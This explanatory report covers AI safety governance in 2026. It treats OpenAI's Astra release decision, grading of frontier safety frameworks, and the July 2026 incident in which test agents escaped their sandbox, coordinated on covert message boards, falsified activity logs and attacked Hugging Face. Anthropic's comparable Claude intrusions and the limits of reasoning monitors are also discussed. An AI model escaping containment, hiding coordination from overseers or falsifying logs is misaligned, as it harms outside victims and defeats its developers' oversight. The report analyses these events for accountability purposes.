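OpenAI faced a similar decision that summer, and its announcements give an unusually detailed record of a central review. On 7 August, the company said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that an unreleased model called Astra had reached the Critical threshold in cybersecurity, which no earlier OpenAI model had reached. It had come to this conclusion the night before. A model reaches that threshold if it can, for example, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human help.

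The company was already under strain because other OpenAI models had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July. The main decisions came within a few weeks.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| After the July attack | Paused some training of its newest models for two weeks |
| 7 August | Paused work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules |
| 18 August | Said its largest planned training run was still on hold |
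| 28 August | Restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra |
| 1 September | Rated Astra Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release |
| 3 September | Released the model as GPT-6 Astra |

Astra went from a first warning to broad release in 27 days, while Anthropic took about two months to get from Mythos Preview to Fable 5. The comparison is a little unfair to OpenAI, because it released Astra's most dangerous abilities in stages. OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that only a small group of testers could at first use the model for advanced cybersecurity work, with wider access for defenders to follow. Everyone else would get the model with those abilities restricted.

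#### Whether OpenAI followed its own framework

For Critical models, the framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. In 2025 the company said it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level.

OpenAI paused the Astra work that failed to meet the new security rules and continued smaller-scale training and testing. This is consistent with the framework if the new rules amounted to a Critical standard, and OpenAI was the judge of whether they did. Even so, OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its security work had caused great cost and delay, and that many Astra workloads were still waiting.

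The update to the framework seems to have come too late for Astra's rating. On 18 August OpenAI was still rewriting the document, most of which dated from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Two weeks later the company rated Astra by the existing definition of Critical and mentioned no new version. A company that writes a standard, applies it and publishes the result within a month may still get the answer right, but outsiders have less to check it against than if the standard had existed first.

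#### The evidence for releasing it

OpenAI had to guard against people misusing Astra and against Astra doing something nobody had authorised. It tested for misuse with attempts to trick Astra into helping with prohibited hacking. Astra refused 91.5% of them, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%.

That is a large improvement, but 8.5% is still high if an attacker keeps trying. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of working, someone who tried 20 times would have about an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and refusal is only the first safeguard. OpenAI also runs classifiers to detect dangerous requests and monitors higher-risk accounts across several conversations, which makes 20 attempts much riskier for the attacker than one.

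To test for the second danger, OpenAI gave models extremely hard hacking tasks and left a tempting way to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. The announcement doesn't give the number of tests, so it's unclear how low Astra's true rate is. If there were 100 tests, for example, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3%. Britain's AI Security Institute later got less reassuring results from its own simulations.

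Neither result establishes how much risk is acceptable. OpenAI concluded that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, a phrase from the framework that has no number attached. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of the release, called Astra the most capable model the company had broadly deployed.

#### Who could stop the work

OpenAI's three announcements before Astra's release do not mention the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation or name the person who made the decision. Under the framework, that person would have been Altman or someone he had designated. The public knows much more about Astra's test scores than about whether any reviewer objected to its release.

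Stopping a training run requires much less authority. OpenAI's monitoring system inspects a model's internal activity as it produces each token (a word or part of a word) and passes anything worrying to more powerful automated investigators. If they find a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the system alerts the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the work unless they can show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

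This puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, and nobody has to find an executive before stopping. It makes sense for a company to let many people stop something but only a few start it, because a mistaken pause wastes some hours of computing, while a mistaken decision to continue could let a model attack someone else's systems. However, OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models.

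### How outsiders graded the frameworks

Outsiders can use a company's own framework to hold it to account only if they can tell what it requires. To find out what these frameworks require, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded those of 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The non-profit SaferAI published the results in December 2025 as *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. For each of the 780 scores, the paper gives a quotation from the framework, the reasoning behind the score and a suggestion for improvement.

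The grades were low, ranging from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling" of 54%, the score a company would get if it copied the best existing answer to every criterion. For example, if there are two equally weighted criteria, one company might score 80% on the first and nothing on the second, while another scores nothing and 60%. They average 40% and 30%, but their peer ceiling is 70%.

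| Area | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Governance (who decides and who checks) | 20% | 75% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |

The gap is widest for governance, where companies have the weakest excuse. Low scores for analysis may partly reflect the state of the science, because nobody yet knows how to measure some of the risks from AI. But other industries worked out long ago how to appoint a risk officer or set up an internal audit. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero. Anthropic scored 75%, while Microsoft, Cohere and the Emirati company G42 each got 25% for mentioning a similar role. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit.

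The study also found that it was often unclear who made the final decision or had a veto, and that companies used phrases such as "may consider" for drastic steps like pausing development. OpenAI's framework fairly clearly gives the final decision to the chief executive, but this may be a weak check on commercial pressure because the chief executive is under the most of it.

Stelling and colleagues graded documents, so their scores don't measure how careful a company is or whether it follows its own rules. They checked whether a commitment was present but did not judge how good it was. Some of them also helped write the risk management proposal they used as the benchmark, and a grader with other priorities would have chosen different criteria or weights. Anthropic's score predates the February 2026 revision of its framework. The broad findings are probably more reliable than the ranking,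 because it takes little judgment to see that a framework never mentions an auditor.

#### Deciding how much risk to accept

All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes a stage at which a company compares the risk it has found with criteria it set earlier and decides whether to release the model. Without those criteria, the decision-maker can call almost any remaining risk acceptable.

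Suppose a company announced that it would accept at most a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that a model contributes to a severe harm (an invented limit). If its reviewers estimated the chance at 1 in 2,000, the chief executive could release the model only by openly breaking the rule or disputing the estimate. If the rule were instead to "sufficiently minimise" the risk, the chief executive could accept the estimate and say that 1 in 2,000 was low enough.

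Nobody can currently estimate such a chance to within a factor of five, and a precise limit might encourage reviewers to adjust their estimates to fit it. Even so, a rough limit would require reviewers to write down a number, which someone could later compare with what happened or with the number for the previous model.

### The dispute over OpenAI's Preparedness team

The quality of a central review also depends on the people who produce the evidence. At OpenAI, the Preparedness team had done this work, assessing whether models posed catastrophic risks and designing ways to contain them. In the summer of 2026 the company reorganized its safety staff, and people then argued publicly about whether that team still existed.

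The first change came in July, when Heidecke's departure became public. Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that OpenAI was merging safety and research under a new vice president. Chen (2026) also reported in *OpenAI's Head Of Safety Is Reportedly Leaving As Part Of Company Reorganization* that an executive overseeing both research and safety teams would replace the head of safety.

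In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July and given the work to senior staff in existing teams, with different people responsible for biology and cybersecurity. Nobody appeared to have lost their job. OpenAI described the change as streamlining ahead of selling shares to the public (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*).

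OpenAI denied the main claim. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told The Next Web on 18 August. The company said its strong research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Next Web added the denial to its article and admitted that it should have asked for comment first. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

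Both accounts describe specialists who each look after one subject, and OpenAI's three subjects are the three that its framework tracks. The accounts differ on whether these specialists are still a team. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May, lists a Head of Preparedness among the people who may propose changes to it, but the spokesperson's statement doesn't mention that post. If nobody holds it, the person with an overview of all three subjects is Jain, who also runs the rest of safety.

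#### What one team can see

Some risks show up only when somebody puts several findings together. In its framework, OpenAI gives the example of a model that is good at hacking and can also work for long periods without direction. Such a model might get past the company's sandboxes or monitoring, and OpenAI could then lose its ability to track every other risk.

To see why this matters, suppose the biology experts think a malicious user has a 1% chance of getting dangerous help if the monitoring works, and a 10% chance if it fails. They assume it works, so they report 1%. Meanwhile the cybersecurity experts find a 20% chance that the model can disable the monitoring. The right figure for biology is then 2.8%, nearly three times what its experts reported, although neither group has made a mistake in its own subject. (All four figures are invented.)

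One team would be more likely to notice this, since its members would read each other's drafts. It can also apply the same standard to each subject. Three specialists working separately may mean different things by "sufficient", and an executive reading their reports might not notice.

The Safety Advisory Group could do some of this work, because it receives the reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards. But it sees only what the specialists chose to write down, and it sees this fairly late in the process. If no specialist asked how a hacking result affects biological risk, the group's members would have to think of the question themselves.

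#### What experts gain by sitting with the builders

There is also a good case for having safety experts work alongside the people training a model. A cybersecurity expert who does this can learn in the first week that the model has become much better at hacking, while a separate team might not hear about it until the model arrives for testing. The expert can also suggest a different design while it is still easy to change, which was Simo's argument for making safety everyone's job.

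Aghion and Tirole's model supports the same conclusion, since engineers might tell a colleague about a worrying result sooner than they would tell a department that can delay their launch.

The danger is that the expert comes to share the builders' deadline and their hopes for the model. Merging research and safety under one executive adds to this danger, because that executive can settle disagreements between the two departments without the chief executive or the board ever learning of them. If the departments have separate heads, either one can take a disagreement to the chief executive or the board.

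Astra is some evidence that reviewers can reach unwelcome conclusions under the new arrangement. About a week after the reported break-up, OpenAI concluded that the model might be Critical, so it delayed training and release. But Astra was an easy case for specialists, because a model that breaks into a well-protected browser is plainly a matter for the cybersecurity expert. The arrangement would be more likely to fail on a model that looked tolerable to each expert separately.

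OpenAI could keep most of the benefits of both embedded and central review. The specialists could stay with the builders, while two or three people outside the research organisation read all the reports, look for connections between them, and send their own view to both the chief executive and the board's committee. These reviewers would need access to the raw test results. Otherwise they would be like an auditor at Meta who sees only the questionnaire answers.

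## Warnings inside OpenAI before the July 2026 Hugging Face attack

A launch review can stop only what somebody proposes to launch. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. The agents under test got out of their isolated environment and broke into outside systems, most seriously those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nobody had told them to. Most of the attack came from an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, so no decision about a release would have prevented it. (Some researchers therefore want boards that oversee internal deployment as well.)

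The attack came out of a safety test. OpenAI runs such tests to learn which safeguards a model needs, and it switches off some protections to measure the model's full ability. Some OpenAI staff had seen parts of the problem more than six weeks before the attack.

### What staff noticed

The dates below come from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What staff noticed | What they did |
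|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using an improvised message board, and forbidden internet access | OpenAI has not described any response |
| 27 June | A security alert, which responders traced to agents in a hacking test and a message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
| 5 July | An outage, and signs that someone had taken control of a shared internal service | Took the service offline, fixed the flaws they had found and rebuilt it |
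| 19 July | Another security alert | Began stopping the tests and investigating |

The hacking tests resumed on 7 July, and the agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI didn't know about the attack while it was happening. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether its data was affected. OpenAI didn't connect the attack to its own agents until 20 July.

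The responders on 27 June had found the message board, which agents used to swap information between tests that OpenAI meant to keep separate. Eight days later, the leaders handling the July incident did not know it existed. "We weren't aware of the agent covert comms at that point," Dane Stuckey, the chief information security officer, wrote on X, according to WIRED. WIRED concluded that nobody had told the right leaders about the discovery, but could not find out why. A spokesperson repeated that, with hindsight, OpenAI could have responded earlier.

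Leaders decided to restart the tests without knowing that agents in separate tests were helping each other. If they had known, they would have had a reason to doubt that closing a few known holes was enough. Rebuilding the service happened to wipe the agents' message board, but the agents made a new one within about a day of the tests resuming.

A scientific panel set up by the UN General Assembly published a brief on the incident on 21 September. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) summarises the panel's finding that engineers saw some unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. In this account the problem was understanding, whereas in WIRED's it was communication. The two were probably linked, because people rarely alert a senior colleague to something they think is minor.

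OpenAI described its own fault differently in two documents published on the same day. Its technical report says that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary, says they "should have".

OpenAI may have had another warning. In September, Fortune reported that outside researchers had found OpenAI's agents posting on a German wiki. The wiki's moderators began deleting the pages in June, and the activity stopped abruptly after visitors with links to OpenAI came to the site. The researchers inferred that OpenAI's staff had found the agents and shut them down, apparently without telling the public. This evidence is circumstantial, and it doesn't show whether anyone told the leaders who handled the July incident.

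### What the outside investigators could check

OpenAI brought in two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from the non-profit Redwood Research for six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the main message board and about 700 had joined the attack.

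Their investigation was about the agents and provides almost no independent evidence about the staff. OpenAI set its scope as 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts they reviewed dated from 7 July or later. The scope excluded the events in May, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned remedies. The researchers also did not see OpenAI's report before publication. Almost everything the public knows about who noticed what therefore comes from OpenAI.

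Wijk and colleagues disclose that METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits. OpenAI could redact non-public information, but the researchers say that it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they noted. They also worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in. They say this worry affected some judgments during drafting and editing, but they stand by their findings.

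Only a handful of the agents considered alerting OpenAI, and none did, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026).

### Who could stop the tests

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that on-call staff determined on 27 June that the test could continue. According to OpenAI, they "advised" that stopping it was not required. If they were only advising, someone else made the decision, and OpenAI has not said who. It also has not named the person who approved the restart on 7 July.

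OpenAI promised clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. This suggests that authority over these decisions had been unclear. Nolan (2026) reported that some safety experts also thought the models might have reached a level of risk at which OpenAI's own policies called for a temporary halt.

The test continued on 27 June because nobody saw a need to stop it. OpenAI's new 30-minute rule makes pausing the default after a severe alert, but it would have helped only if OpenAI had classed the June alert as severe, and its staff did not consider it severe at the time.

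The right to stop work is also of limited use without a quick way to stop it. OpenAI began blocking the hacking test on 20 July, but staff did not report that they had shut down all work on that family of research models until 23 July. On 29 July they found one more version and shut that down too. OpenAI is now building tools that can halt tests of a given type across the company. It also wants tests to stop automatically if the people on call don't answer.

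### Brockman's defence

In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* (September 2026), the interviewer said OpenAI had not seemed particularly concerned about cybersecurity before the attack. OpenAI had been talking since February about models that were good at hacking, but had not used them to check whether its own test environment was secure.

Brockman replied that the tests did run in a sandbox (an isolated environment) and that the agents had been very creative in getting out. He argued that OpenAI would have made much less progress if it had started a few months earlier, because the models were less capable. He accepted, though, that it might have been right to start then. Since the attack, OpenAI had moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work and used its Astra model to look for weaknesses in its systems.

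The argument about capability is reasonable for February but not for June, because by 26 May agents had found a way out to the internet. Models that can find a hole in a sandbox while working on something else could presumably find it when asked.

Brockman also said that early in 2026 some of OpenAI's best engineers had built a new sandbox that was as secure as they could make it on cloud infrastructure. He didn't say whether the July tests used it, so it's unclear whether that sandbox failed or OpenAI ran some of its riskiest tests outside it.

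This exchange was about the strength of the sandbox, and neither man mentioned the warnings in May and June. Leaving agents running after staff have seen them get round the controls is harder to excuse than failing to predict an unknown flaw in the software.

### What Anthropic found when it looked

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic began searching the records of its own hacking tests. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), it reviewed 141,006 runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. It stopped all such tests on the first day, when it saw signs that Claude might have been online. By 24 July it had found three incidents, involving six runs, in which Claude had broken into the systems of real organisations.

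The test instructions said that Claude had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the tests. Neither company had noticed the three incidents, although the earliest dated from April. The two victims that Anthropic could reach had not noticed them either.

Anthropic stopped its tests on a suspicion, while OpenAI's on-call staff had let theirs continue in June. This comparison makes Anthropic look better than it should, because Anthropic had just read about what happened at OpenAI and the on-call staff had no such example.

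Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. Someone who read 1,000 randomly chosen transcripts would have had only about a 4% chance of finding any of them, so Anthropic needed to search for this behaviour specifically. In August it discovered a set of transcripts that its AI-run search had missed, containing a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found nothing else as serious.

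Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It later concluded that Claude had tended to dismiss good evidence that its targets were real, and said it had overstated the earlier claim because it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. OpenAI published its report about five weeks after its own disclosure, and that report may also need correcting.

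METR has agreed to investigate Anthropic's incidents for at least eight weeks. Anthropic's employees will be allowed to share confidential information, so METR could examine what staff knew, which its work at OpenAI did not cover.

### Whether team autonomy delayed the alarm

In its explanation, OpenAI emphasizes monitoring. Before the attack, it had automated systems that read the reasoning that models write down as they work. These systems covered many training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not the July tests. OpenAI says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

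A company run strictly from the top could have left the same gap. Anthropic's incidents support this explanation, because the company had no reported warnings to overlook, and nobody there seems to have noticed anything until it looked for problems. WIRED reported that models from Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot had been involved in similar episodes.

OpenAI's estimate may be optimistic because the company improved its monitors after learning what to look for. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that such monitoring offers little practical protection, because spotting a problem in one transcript is much easier than raising an alarm across millions. Anthropic found that one of its new monitors would have missed the company's most worrying incident, because Claude's reasoning led the monitor to classify the targets as simulated.

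More importantly, the monitoring would have given OpenAI about a day of warning, while its own people had warned it more than six weeks ahead in May and two weeks ahead in June. Better monitoring would have helped, but OpenAI also failed to use the information it had.

That failure was organisational, but team autonomy didn't necessarily cause it. Autonomy could have contributed if each team dealt only with the incidents it saw and nobody was responsible for connecting them. An agent on a message board, a security alert and an outage might each look minor, but together they show agents repeatedly getting past OpenAI's controls. OpenAI wrote that recognising such behaviour can require several specialist teams, and it is centralising its incident response. Brockman said the company now needed teams "working together very tightly". Both remarks suggest the teams had been too separate.

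On the other hand, the on-call responders who saw no need to stop the test on 27 June presumably worked for the whole company, not just the team running the test. A hierarchy can lose warnings too. If a half-understood report has to go through three managers, and each has a 70% chance of passing it on (an invented figure), it reaches the top only about a third of the time. Stopping a test doesn't require central control either. Rosenbacke and colleagues point to Toyota's production lines, where any worker can pull a cord to stop the factory and nobody may punish them for it. This is also delegation, and it might have worked better for OpenAI than a longer chain of command.

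The disputed reorganisation of OpenAI's Preparedness team can't explain the missed warnings, because it reportedly happened at the end of July.

The published evidence is not enough to determine how much autonomy mattered. OpenAI has not said which team saw the message board in May, whether that team told anyone, or whether the researchers who wanted the test results had a say on 27 June. There is also no clearly top-down AI company with a similar record to compare it with. Staff messages from May and June would probably answer more of these questions than another study of the agents.

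### Lawsuits and investigations

Those messages may become public in court. WIRED reported that attorneys general from 15 US states asked OpenAI to preserve evidence soon after the disclosure, and that Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company in August. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026).

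The early warnings matter to that claim. OpenAI could argue that nobody would have expected agents to combine several unknown software flaws and attack another company. California could reply that OpenAI's staff saw agents reach the internet in May, and that OpenAI has written that it should have responded earlier. A court might then have to consider whether a company "knew" something its responders had found out but its security leaders had not.

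By mid-October, the European Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). On 4 December, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

It may find that the law does not cover the attack. Küsters argues that the attack probably falls outside the reporting rules of the EU's AI Act, because Article 2(8) exempts testing before a model goes on the market. The exemption seems to fit the internal research model well, but it fits GPT-5.6 Sol less well, because OpenAI sells that model to customers and some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on it. If Küsters is right, a company might have to report a serious incident involving a model it sells,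 but not the same incident involving a model it is still testing.

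## Laws and proposals on who must answer for a release

California and New York have passed laws on the most capable AI models, including models that a company uses only internally. The EU has a code of practice on the same subject. Under all three, a company can still let a product team launch an ordinary feature. They matter more for new models, mainly because a company that breaks its own published rules can now also be breaking the law.

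### California's SB 53

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its full requirements apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to the copy of the law in AGORA, an archive of AI legislation (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Each company must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage. The law counts only some causes, such as help with making weapons, cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, and models that escape control.

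The framework has to describe the company's internal governance and how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally". The law doesn't require a chief executive, a board or a safety officer to make that decision, so a company could give it to the team that built the model if the framework allowed this.

A company can owe up to $1 million each time it violates a rule it has published. If a product team released one of OpenAI's riskiest models without the approval that the company's Preparedness Framework requires, OpenAI would be breaking California law. But Altman could designate the head of that team to give the approval, and OpenAI could also change the rule. A company has 30 days after a material change to publish the new version and its reasons, so OpenAI could release a model under the new rule before disclosing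 the change.

The law requires a large developer to publish a summary of its risk assessments no later than the day it releases a new frontier model. Google published its model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after releasing the model, a delay that would now be illegal for any model above the law's threshold.

The penalty is small for companies of this size, since a single maximum fine would be at most 0.2% of a covered company's annual revenue. Only the attorney general can sue. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) calls the regime "foundational but limited" and asks whether disclosure is an adequate response to catastrophic risk. An earlier draft, described in a California State Assembly committee analysis, would have required yearly outside audits from 2030 to check whether companies followed their own rules. The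 final law has no such requirement, so the state will probably learn of most violations from employees or after something has gone wrong.

### New York and the European Union

New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. Much of the act follows California's law, but the text published by the New York State Senate requires companies to describe their procedures "in detail", and a new state office will enforce the act. Developers' fees will fund the office, which can also write rules, according to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*.

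The New York State Senate's original text required each company to "designate senior personnel to be responsible for ensuring compliance". The state repealed that article in March and replaced it with one much closer to California's, which requires internal governance practices but not a named officer. A later bill in the New York State Senate would make the new office set minimum standards for companies' frameworks by July 2028, leaving companies less freedom to choose the rules they are held to.

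The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, or they can show compliance another way. Meta declined to sign in 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Commitment 8 of that chapter has the most specific rules on responsibility. It makes senior executives responsible for the risks from the company's models, though they may assign tasks to managers below them. Another executive, who must not also run research or product development, supports and monitors the work. A board committee or an independent body oversees it.

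The table compares the main terms. The source for the EU's incident deadlines is *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026).

| | California | New York | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
| Who has the full duties | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Developers of models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
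| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### Which releases a product team may approve

All three allow a product team to approve ordinary features, and usually a new system prompt or a small change in behaviour. California requires a new report when a company has "substantially modified" a frontier model, but each company sets its own criteria for what counts. OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update would probably not have met them, and flattery isn't one of the law's catastrophic risks. The Federal Trade Commission's privacy order against Meta affects everyday launches much more.

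California lets a company delegate the decision to release a new frontier model if the company's own framework allows it, and New York seems to do the same. A company that has signed the EU Code could still let a product team make the final decision to launch, but an executive would have to be responsible for the risk.

### Reporting incidents and protecting staff

It is unclear whether California's law required OpenAI to report the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. Nobody died, and the damage was presumably far below $1 billion. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, but it excludes tests designed to bring out such deception. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that the agents falsified their activity logs. OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking rather than deception, so the exclusion might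 not apply.

California's lawsuit over the attack suggests that these reports may leave out a lot. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details of all the incidents. The complaint's caption cites the state's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws, not SB 53.

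SB 53 also protects staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A company may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a superior that its activities pose a catastrophic danger or break this law. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Other employees must rely on California's general whistleblower law.

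Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports and share the reports with directors at least once a quarter, which may be too slow. At OpenAI, about two weeks passed between the security alert of 27 June and the break-in at Hugging Face, so a report made through this channel in June could lawfully have reached the directors after the attack.

### A name on every decision

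None of these laws appears to require a company to name the person who approved a particular release. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke and colleagues propose putting a person's name on every consequential decision, in a five-stage record that the company begins before it acts. The table shows a completed record for Stand-in, an invented feature that answers routine emails in a user's name while the user is on holiday.

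| Stage | What the record must show | Entry for Stand-in |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Who supplied it | The product team. In a two-week trial, users said they would not have sent 30 of 10,000 replies |
| Challenge | Who objected beforehand, and what they said | Joe Park, a privacy engineer. Replies can tell strangers that a user is away from home, so limit them to existing contacts and run a second trial |
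| Decision | Who decided, and how they answered the objection | Ana Ruiz, head of email. She accepted the limit but refused the second trial, because the first was large enough |
| Stopping and undoing | Whether either is still possible | The engineer on call can switch Stand-in off in ten minutes. Nobody can recall a reply already sent |
| Outcome | What happened afterwards | After a month, three users complained about replies to former partners still in their contacts. Ruiz let users exclude people |

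Park's pay and promotion must not depend on the launch. A public summary would show that Ruiz made the decision, that somebody challenged it, and what happened. Only an independent supervisor would receive Park's name, so that junior staff can object safely.

Writing the fourth entry might change the decision, because it shows that Ruiz can withdraw the feature but not the emails it has already sent. If Stand-in sends 500,000 replies a day at full scale, about 1,500 of them will be ones that users wouldn't have sent, and Ruiz has to accept that number in her own name.

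From an honest record of this kind, Google's leaders would have learned that two reviewers wanted to block Bard. The record would also have named the person who approved the GPT-4o update, whom OpenAI has never identified. Launches could still be delegated, since Ruiz could be part of the team. But Rosenbacke and colleagues want the named person to be senior enough for naming them to be meaningful, so a company that lets junior engineers launch features would have to give some of those decisions to more senior staff.

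#### Paperwork and blame

If Meta kept such a record for each of its 1,800 monthly reviews, and each record took three hours of staff time (an invented figure), the work would need about 34 full-time staff. The proposal covers only consequential decisions, which should exclude most of those reviews. But Rosenbacke and colleagues want "consequential" to include earlier choices, such as which tests to run and which incidents to class as minor. The June 2026 decision to let OpenAI's hacking test continue shows why, but the staff involved thought the matter was minor and might not have opened a record even under such a rule.

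Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that a record can be useless. A company might log an objection only after making the decision, or keep careful records that never affect what it decides. They suggest publishing how many decisions changed after a challenge, and holding a public review after serious harm. The count would help, though a company could inflate it by raising trivial objections and accepting them.

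A named person may also become a scapegoat or grow too cautious. The paper compares this to a surgeon who keeps a low death rate by refusing the sickest patients. It proposes that reviewers judge how the person decided and ignore how things turned out. Ruiz would be safe if she had disclosed the evidence and answered Park in writing, even if Stand-in later caused a disaster. This standard is fair but hard to apply once everyone knows about the disaster, and Ruiz might not trust the reviewers to apply it. The paper concedes that its proposal only narrows the problem.

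### A supervisor who can stop a release

Rosenbacke and colleagues also want an independent team inside each leading AI company, with the same access as employees and the authority to stop training runs above a set size, releases of models above a set capability, and the use of agents outside a sandbox. Stand-in probably wouldn't need the team's permission to launch, unless its agent counted as working outside a sandbox. A pooled fund would pay the team, so no company could punish it by cutting its pay.

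The supervisor would still depend on the company for information and for help understanding it. The paper acknowledges this and proposes partial remedies, such as publishing every limit on access and hiring outside technical advisers. It also warns that supervisors may not use their powers. Switzerland's financial regulator, for example, had worried about Credit Suisse for years but never used its strongest power before the bank collapsed in 2023.

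AI companies have adopted only the access part of the proposal. In September 2026 Anthropic promised outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access, and OpenAI committed to the same, but neither gave the evaluators the power to stop anything. A company acting alone would have good reason to refuse them that power, since a stop would delay it while its rivals carried on. The paper therefore suggests that the power should take effect only after a set number of companies have agreed to it.

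#### Time to build and time to check

Under the third proposal, a company would publish how long each new generation of model takes to go from the start of training to being ready for release, and how long an independent team needs to complete a review that it defined in advance. The company would also announce which checks it must finish before taking the next major step.

Suppose a company finishes a model every two months, and its only review team needs three months for each. After a year it has finished six models and reviewed at most four. Rosenbacke and colleagues call unresolved findings that carry over into the next generation "review debt". They don't claim that checking must be faster than building. A fast review may also be a bad one, and they expect companies to manipulate both the building and review times, for example by counting building time from a late start date.

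A company could publish these durations, its decision records and a list of who can stop what without waiting for a law or its competitors. OpenAI's framework contains part of such a list for its most capable models. No large developer appears to have adopted the full decision record or to track both durations.

Three of the paper's four authors disclose that they work on tools for this kind of decision review, so they may gain if companies adopt it. The paper supports the design mostly with organisational theory and 50 analogies, including football referees and the testing of British coins. The authors say the analogies are illustrations and don't prove that the measures would work for AI.

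### A board for models used inside the company

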